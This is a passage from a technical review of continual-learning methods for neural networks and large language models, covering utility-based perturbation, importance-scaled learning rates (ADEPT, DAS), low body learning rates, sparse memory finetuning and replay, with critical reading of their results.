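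A bigger network removed most of the differences between the real-valued methods. With 2,000 hidden units, MESU reached 93.0% on the last five of 1,000 tasks, SI 92.8%, online EWC 91.5% and plain SGD 90.6%. BiMU reached 95.2%, while the hidden-weight rule stayed at chance. Shorter sequences also narrowed the gaps. On 12 object-recognition tasks with changing light, clutter and occlusion, BiMU scored 90.6%, BayesBiNN 89.4% and SGD 88.0%.

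### Protecting useful weights and adding noise to the rest

MESU and BiMU are designed to keep learning rates from collapsing, not to revive dormant units. Elsayed and Mahmood address both problems with utility-based perturbed gradient descent (UPGD). A weight's utility is how much the loss on the current example would rise if the weight were zero. Testing each weight in turn would take far too long, so they approximate the utility from the slope g and the curvature h of the loss:

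U ≈ −g·w + ½h·w²

For a weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2, the first term gives a utility of 0.1. In a small test, this formula ranked weights more accurately than their size or squared gradient did. The main experiments used only the first term, which became less accurate once learning levelled off.

UPGD keeps a running average of each weight's utility, converts it into a number Ū between 0 and 1, and updates the weight by

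w ← w − α(g + ξ)(1 − Ū)

where ξ is random noise. The same factor reduces both the gradient and the noise, so useful weights change less and the rest receive larger random pushes. These pushes can move a dormant unit's weights until the unit responds to some inputs again.

The protection is milder than it looks from the formula, and no weight ever freezes. Elsayed and Mahmood set Ū to sigmoid(U/U_max), where U_max is the highest utility in the network. The most useful weight has Ū = 0.73 and a rate factor of 0.27, while a weight with zero utility has a factor of 0.5, so the most useful weight learns about half as fast. The version in the main experiments, UPGD-W, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, however useful it is.

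Utility also depends on recent examples, not on old tasks. A weight that only an old task needs gradually loses its utility and its protection. UPGD can therefore preserve features successive tasks share, but it has no way to preserve a skill the network has stopped using.

The experiments reflect this aim. Each network learned from a stream of a million examples, one at a time, with no stored data and no task boundaries. Elsayed and Mahmood measured forgetting by whether accuracy on new tasks rose or fell over the stream, and didn't test the network on old tasks again. The streams differed in what the network could reuse:

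- In input-permuted MNIST, the pixels were shuffled anew every 5,000 examples, so old features became useless. Streaming versions of EWC, SI and MAS got steadily worse, while UPGD-W and Shrink and Perturb kept their accuracy.
- In label-permuted CIFAR-10, the labels were shuffled every 2,500 examples while the images stayed the same, so old features remained useful. AdamW peaked at slightly above 40%, while methods that protect weights kept improving.
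- Label-permuted EMNIST has 47 classes of letters and digits, and most methods lost plasticity on it. UPGD-W kept improving, but the streaming version of SI got worse.
- On label-permuted mini-ImageNet, with 100 classes, the methods that protect weights did best. Shrink and Perturb only held steady at a lower level.

Shrink and Perturb shrinks all weights and adds equal noise to each, so it protects none of them. Its results show that noise and shrinkage can maintain plasticity, but that a network also needs some protection to build on what it has learned. UPGD-W was among the few methods that did well both when old features stayed useful and when they didn't. Streaming EWC did well in the first case and poorly in the second.

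Elsayed and Mahmood also tried a variant of UPGD that reduces only the noise on useful weights and leaves their gradients at full size. It maintained plasticity on input-permuted MNIST, but by design it can't prevent forgetting. They also trained simulated robots with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for much longer than usual. Performance rose and then declined with Adam, but kept improving with an adaptive version of UPGD.

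### What each remedy gives up

All these methods keep a network plastic by weakening its hold on old tasks, but they do so in different ways.

| Remedy | Examples | What happens to a memory that recent tasks don't use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance that fades | Online EWC, Leon's rule | It stays in place until new training overwrites it |
| A floor on the learning rate | SynGAP | Conflicting gradients wear it away slowly, however important it is |
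| A pull towards a prior | MESU, BiMU | It fades even if nothing overwrites it |
| Added noise | Shrink and Perturb, UPGD | Random changes to its weights build up |

Letting importance fade does the least direct damage to old skills. A weight that has lost its protection keeps its value until training on a new task changes it, so an old skill can survive if later tasks don't use the same weights. But removing protection can't reactivate a dormant unit.

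A minimum learning rate, like the small constant that Aguilar and colleagues add in SynGAP, ensures that no weight freezes completely, but by itself it restores little plasticity. If the minimum is 1% of the normal rate, a fully protected weight takes about a hundred times as long to learn something new, and over a long enough period these small updates still erase the old memory.

Pulling weights towards a prior frees capacity for new tasks in advance, and keeps the weights from becoming so large or so certain that they are hard to change. MESU and BiMU pull less on weights with low uncertainty, which delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. Ordinary weight decay lacks this protection because it doesn't take uncertainty into account.

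Like the pull towards a prior, noise changes weights even when their gradient is zero, but it pushes them in random directions. The damage grows slowly because random steps partly cancel. If each step adds noise of about 0.0001 to a weight, the weight typically drifts by 0.01 after 10,000 steps and by 0.1 after a million. The drift harms performance on old tasks most where the loss is steep. UPGD's mild protection reduces it only for weights that are still in use.

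None of these papers compares the four remedies at equal accuracy on old tasks, so the evidence doesn't show which one allows the most plasticity for a given amount of forgetting. The right choice also depends on the data. A robot that adapts to changing conditions may lose little by forgetting tasks from hundreds of changes ago. A network that must keep every skill needs more capacity, or it will eventually learn new tasks badly.

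## Does it work in large pretrained models?

When someone adapts a large pretrained model to a new subject, the old task is everything the model learned in pretraining. For a language model, that means general knowledge and language skills learned from an enormous amount of text. Developers often release a model's weights without this text, and even for those who have it, running the model over all of it again would take too much compute. They therefore have to estimate each weight's importance from a small sample of the text or from a substitute for it.

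The exact Fisher information is also infeasible to compute, because it sums over every possible label. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so at every position in the text, the possible labels are all the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000.

Memory is the other obstacle. The table shows the memory needed for a model with 7 billion weights, trained with Adam in a common setup. This setup uses 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, their gradients and Adam's two running averages. Each additional number takes 4 bytes.

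| Method | Bytes per weight | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 16 | 112 GB |
| Rate scaling, one importance value per weight | 20 | 140 GB |
| EWC, one importance value and one anchor per weight | 24 | 168 GB |

Storing the extra numbers at half precision would halve the added memory to 14 GB, which is still as much as the model itself takes up in 16-bit form. Most methods for large models therefore give one learning rate to each group of weights. A typical model of this size has about half a million neurons and attention heads, so storing one value for each takes about 2 MB.

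### ADEPT: new layers with unequal rates

*ADEPT* describes a method that combines rate scaling with added layers. Its developers trained language models on about 15 billion tokens of mathematical or medical text and tried to preserve their general knowledge. The method works as follows:

1. Skip each layer in turn and record how much the loss rises on 580 general-knowledge questions, 285 in English and 295 in Chinese. A larger rise means a more important layer.
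2. Copy the least important layers, usually four. Set each copy's output weights to zero, so that it has no effect at first.
3. Freeze the original model and train only the copies.
4. Divide each copy into parts, such as the query weights in its attention mechanism, and estimate each part's importance I from the average of weight times gradient.
5. Give each part the learning rate 2(1 − I)η, where η is the base rate. Recalculate every 500 steps.

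A part with an importance of 0.25 learns at 1.5 times the base rate η, and a part with 0.75 learns at half of it. The factor of 2 is meant to keep the average rate at η, which works only if the average importance is ½, and the published procedure doesn't rescale importance to ensure that. The raw products of weight and gradient are usually close to zero in a well-trained model. In a fresh copy they are exactly zero, because either the weights or their gradients are zero. As written, the rule would therefore start every part at twice the base rate.

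### What the optimality argument assumes

The developers also argue that unequal rates are the best choice for a given average rate. They derive an upper bound on F, the rise in the model's loss on general text:

F ≤ TG · Σ n·I·η_part + ½βT²G² · Σ n·η_part²

The sums run over the parts. Each part has n weights, importance I and learning rate η_part. T is the number of steps, G is the largest gradient on the new data, and β limits how sharply the general loss can curve. With the average rate fixed at η, the bound is lowest when

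η_part = η − (I − Ī)/(βTG)

where Ī is the average importance. More important parts get lower rates, and the relationship is a straight line, as in ADEPT.

However, the slope of this line depends on the training length T. As T grows, the best learning rates become almost equal, because the second term in the bound penalizes large weight changes regardless of the weights' importance. ADEPT uses the same slope for any T.

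The argument also treats importance as the slope of the general loss and assumes the same limit on curvature for every weight. At a minimum of the general loss, every slope is zero, so the argument gives no reason for unequal rates. EWC starts from such a minimum and relies on the differences in curvature that the ADEPT bound ignores. The proof also switches between three definitions of importance: the gradient, its absolute value, and the weight times the gradient.

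The remaining assumptions are that training uses plain gradient descent, that layers act independently and that the model stays nearly linear around its starting weights. The last assumption is more plausible here than in most networks, since only a few added layers change. But the bound covers only forgetting, so it doesn't show that the same rates are good for learning the new subject.

### ADEPT's results

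The table shows accuracy for a small model trained on mathematics and a larger one trained on medicine. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. For replay, the training data included about one token of general text for every eight tokens on the new subject. LLaMA-Pro adds evenly spaced layers and trains them all at the same learning rate. LoRA freezes the model and trains small added matrices.

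| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU | Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | Llama3-8B, MMLU | Llama3-8B, MedQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 62.6% | 57.6% | 65.3% | 58.9% |
| All weights, one rate | 60.1% | 51.9% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Replay | 60.7% | 54.7% | 60.0% | 59.1% |
| LLaMA-Pro | 61.5% | 60.0% | 64.2% | 59.9% |
| LoRA | 60.1% | 59.5% | 64.3% | 58.8% |
| ADEPT | 62.6% | 70.5% | 65.2% | 61.2% |

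ADEPT kept almost all of the models' general knowledge and learned the new subjects best. It also trained faster, because backpropagation only has to run through the last few layers. Qwen3-8B took three and a half days on medical text, compared with more than eight for full training. Still, some of the baselines look weak. Training all of Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics made it worse at GSM8K, which suggests a poor choice of data or settings. With Qwen3-8B, full training raised GSM8K accuracy from 70.0% to 80.2%, much closer to ADEPT's 83.9%.

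Freezing the original weights probably explains much of the retention. To separate the effect of the learning rates from the effect of the added layers, the developers trained the same copied layers at a single learning rate. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B after medical training. CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, and CMB is a Chinese medical exam.

| Version | MMLU | CMMLU | MedQA | CMB |
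| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 62.6% | 66.9% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Evenly spaced new layers, one rate | 59.8% | 65.5% | 50.4% | 63.5% |
| Copies of the least important layers, one rate | 61.6% | 64.3% | 49.2% | 64.4% |
| The same copies, unequal rates (ADEPT) | 62.8% | 66.9% | 50.8% | 65.4% |

Unequal rates added 1 to 3 points on all four tests. On Llama3-8B, they added about 10 points on each of two Chinese medical exams. Such a large gain in new learning is odd for a rule meant to protect old knowledge. The reason may be that the average rate was higher with ADEPT, which the missing rescaling step would allow. The ablation shows that the rule helped, but without a shuffled control or a well-tuned single rate, it doesn't show that the importance estimates were the reason.

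The opposite ablation kept the unequal learning rates but removed the added layers. Its results for Qwen3-1.7B are identical to the LoRA results in the main comparison, probably because of a copying error, which makes this ablation harder to use. On Llama3-8B, removing the layers lowered MMLU from 65% to about 58%, so the added capacity helped retention.

The developers measured importance on practice questions from MMLU and CMMLU, then used the same two benchmarks to test retention. This overlap doesn't seem to explain the retention, because Qwen3-1.7B kept the same MMLU score when they measured importance on 1,000 educational web pages instead. But it learned less medicine, scoring 49.4% on MedQA and 63.1% on CMB.

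### Measuring importance without the old data

*Continual Pre-training of Language Models* (Ke, Shao and colleagues, 2023) estimates general importance using only text from the new subject. The method runs the same text through the model twice, with different random dropout, and measures how much the two outputs differ. A neuron or attention head counts as important if scaling its output would strongly affect this difference. The idea is that units which keep the model's output stable also hold its general knowledge.

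Their method, DAS, rescales importance within each layer to between 0 and 1, then multiplies the gradients of each unit's weights by 1 minus the unit's importance. Konishi and colleagues used the same kind of soft masking in image classifiers. After each subject, DAS measures importance on that subject's text and keeps the highest value so far. It also adds a loss term that encourages the model to learn features unlike those it already has.

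Ke and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an early language model, on six collections of reviews and scientific papers, one after another. They then fine-tuned the model on a labelled task from each collection's field. The table gives average accuracy on these tasks, and forgetting in percentage points. Negative forgetting means that training on later collections helped with earlier ones.

| Version | Accuracy | Forgetting |
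| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 80.77% | 1.05 |
| EWC | 79.68% | −0.01 |
| Soft masking only | 80.89% | −0.23 |
| Added loss term only | 81.48% | −0.12 |
| Both, with random importance | 81.15% | 0.26 |
| Both (DAS) | 81.91% | −0.60 |

Soft masking alone removed the forgetting but barely changed average accuracy. Using random importance values did slightly worse than no masking, which suggests the importance estimates carry useful information. But the random values also affected the added loss term, and the differences are less than a point. If training used Adam, Adam may have cancelled part of the masking.

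The substitute for the pretraining data worked surprisingly well. Accuracy was a point lower, at 80.88%, when Ke and colleagues instead measured importance with RoBERTa's ordinary loss on Wikipedia text. But none of these tests measured general language ability directly, and fine-tuning before each test may have restored some of what the model had forgotten.

*Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to newer models. The method scores each weight by its effect on the model's next-token predictions and protects the highest-scoring ones. It consistently outperformed existing methods in both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

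### One low rate for the whole pretrained network

A much simpler rule is to treat all the pretrained weights as important. *SLCA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained an image model, pretrained on ImageNet, on a sequence of new classes. Earlier work had used a learning rate of 0.005 for the whole network. *SLCA* lowered it to 0.0001 for the pretrained body and raised it to 0.01 for the new output layer, which has to learn from scratch.

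The table shows final accuracy in the class-incremental setting. The first row is calculated from the improvements that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Method | Split CIFAR-100 | Split ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rate for the whole network | 41.8% | 27.0% |
| Low rate for the body | 88.9% | 71.8% |
| Low rate for the body, plus EWC | 89.3% | 70.3% |
| Low rate for the body, plus output correction (SLCA) | 91.5% | 77.0% |
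| All classes together | 93.2% | 79.6% |

Lowering the learning rate raised accuracy by about 45 points on both benchmarks, and adding EWC after that made no clear difference. The lower rate hardly improved training on all the classes together, so its benefit came from reducing interference between tasks.

This result looks very different from the one in small networks, where cutting the learning rate uniformly performed much worse than importance-based methods. A likely reason is that a pretrained body already has features suited to the new classes and needs only small adjustments, while a network that starts from random weights has to change a great deal to learn anything.

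Most of the remaining error was in the output layer. When Zhang and colleagues kept the final body and trained a new output layer on all the classes, accuracy almost matched joint training. SLCA corrects the output layer without old images. It stores the mean and spread of each class's features, then trains the layer on random samples from distributions with those means and spreads. *SLCA++* (2024) combines the same two-rate rule with LoRA.

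*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea from two speeds to many. It replaces some of a language model's layers with a series of memory blocks that update at different frequencies. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, while slow ones retain knowledge longer and can help restore what the fast ones lose. This resembles Benna and Fusi's chain of hidden variables more than rate scaling, because a block's speed depends on its place in the series, not on how important its weights are. The researchers tested the design on learning new languages, new classes and new documents.

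### Slowing the words that the new data leave out

*A Deafening Silence* traced much of the forgetting in language models to the output layer, which has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. When the training text is in Korean, many English tokens never appear as the correct answer, so every training step pushes their probabilities down slightly. The gradients for these tokens are tiny but always point the same way, and Adam turns them into nearly full-size steps.

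The remedy in *A Deafening Silence* is to raise ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ in the output layer only. This multiplies each step by about √v̂/(√v̂ + ε). A weight with √v̂ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ moves at 0.05% of Adam's normal speed, and one with √v̂ = 10⁻⁴ moves at 50%. The change needs no extra memory or old data.

This rule slows the weights with the smallest gradients on new data, as measured by v̂, and the English tokens are missing from that data. Rate scaling based on the Fisher information slows the weights with the largest gradients on old data, where those tokens are common, so the two rules can protect the same weights.

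The researchers trained eight models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, on 40 million tokens of Korean text. In seven of them, the method removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting, and any difference in how well they learned Korean was within the normal variation between runs. The smallest model needed a lower learning rate before the method worked. In one model, the method removed little of the forgetting in two of six runs, and those runs also learned less Korean.

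In Qwen2.5-0.5B, freezing the rows of the output layer with the smallest v̂ removed 43% of the forgetting without reducing learning, while freezing random rows removed 12% and reduced learning by 4.5%. But lowering the learning rate of the whole output layer gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as raising ε, so a separate rate for each weight may not be necessary.

The method helps most when the new text lacks much of the old vocabulary. In three models fine-tuned on English instructions, it removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, because most of the harmful changes were in the body of the network. Applying the same method to the body's weights, which hold both old and new knowledge, removed more of the forgetting but also reduced learning in one of two models.

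### Updating only a few memory slots

Sparse methods avoid storing a rate for every weight by changing only a few weights at each step. MoFO, an optimizer that Yupeng Chen and colleagues published in 2025, updates only the weights with the largest momentum in each block of the network. This limits how far the model moves from its pretrained state, but MoFO selects weights by their relevance to the new data rather than their importance to the old data.

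Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, take both into account. Their language model has 1.3 billion weights, and a memory of a million slots replaces part of one layer. Each token looks up only 32 slots in each of four parallel searches. During fine-tuning, the method ranks slots by

score = (share of this batch's lookups) × log[(B + 1)/(b + 1)]

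where B is the number of background batches of general text and b is how many of them used the slot. Suppose B is 1,000. A slot that accounts for 1% of lookups but appears in every background batch scores 0. A slot with 0.2% of lookups that appears in none scores 0.014. The method updates only the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts one at a time, updating 500 slots at each step, or 0.05% of the memory. The model's F1 score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions, then fell by 11%. F1 measures how well answers match the correct ones. The score fell by 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning, though neither method learned the new facts better.

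Part of this gap comes from the optimizer, because the sparse method used SGD and the others used AdamW. When all the methods used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot less. Full fine-tuning also did worse than the sparse method when both used SGD. It neither learned nor forgot measurably at learning rates up to 0.00005. At a learning rate of 0.2, its F1 score on the new facts rose from 0.36 to 0.65, but its score on NaturalQuestions fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The sparse method scored above 0.7 on the new facts.

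Lin and colleagues also tested whether updating few slots was enough by itself to prevent forgetting. When they updated the same number of slots but ranked them only by how often the current batch used them, the model learned about as much but forgot more. This is good evidence that avoiding slots important for general text reduces forgetting. The method can avoid them with little loss of learning because the memory keeps general and specific knowledge partly separate, which ordinary layers don't.

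Most existing models have no such memory. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced parts of three layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B with memories, then retrained the memories on general instructions to repair the damage this caused. The modified model learned new facts with little forgetting. Full fine-tuning harmed mathematical reasoning and taught the new facts poorly, so it was a weak baseline. A second scoring rule retained more than the first on one set of questions and less on another.

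### Against replay, LoRA and a lower shared rate

The simplest alternatives also reduce forgetting, but they usually reduce learning too. In the Korean tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a penalty that pulled all weights equally towards their pretrained values reduced learning, as did a lower shared learning rate. LoRA reduced forgetting by 12% and learning by 27%. The researchers left out EWC because they had no original data from which to compute the Fisher, so these tests don't show how well an importance-based penalty would have worked.

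Replay is a stronger alternative when some general text is available. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes it as widely used and often effective in continued pretraining. Replay also makes the choice of learning rate less critical. In *GeRe* (2025), a method that replays general text kept its performance stable when the learning rate rose threefold in full fine-tuning or tenfold with LoRA. The comparison methods fell to about 25% on MMLU, the level expected from guessing.

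Replay and slower learning work well together. The table shows how much the loss on older text rose after Korean training, with and without 1% replay.

| Protection | Qwen2.5-0.5B | OLMo-2-1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.137 | 0.400 |
| 1% replay | 0.099 | 0.246 |
| Slower output layer | 0.042 | 0.228 |
| Both | 0.028 | 0.102 |

In small networks, protecting weights became less necessary once there were enough stored examples to replay. One per cent replay is a small amount, so adding protection might help less with more replay. In ADEPT's comparison, the model still forgot more with a much larger share of replay than with its original weights frozen, though the replay version did not protect important weights.

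### Whether safety training survives

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data are harmless. Boyi Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that restricting changes to the weights most closely linked to this behaviour, which seems a natural use of importance estimates, was not enough to preserve a model's safety training.

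Retaining general knowledge doesn't show that a model has kept its safety behaviour either. ADEPT's developers tested school and exam subjects, Lin and colleagues tested factual questions and reasoning, and the Korean experiments mainly measured how well models predicted older text. A model could keep its scores on all of these and still refuse fewer dangerous requests, so anyone who protects weights during fine-tuning needs to test safety behaviour separately.
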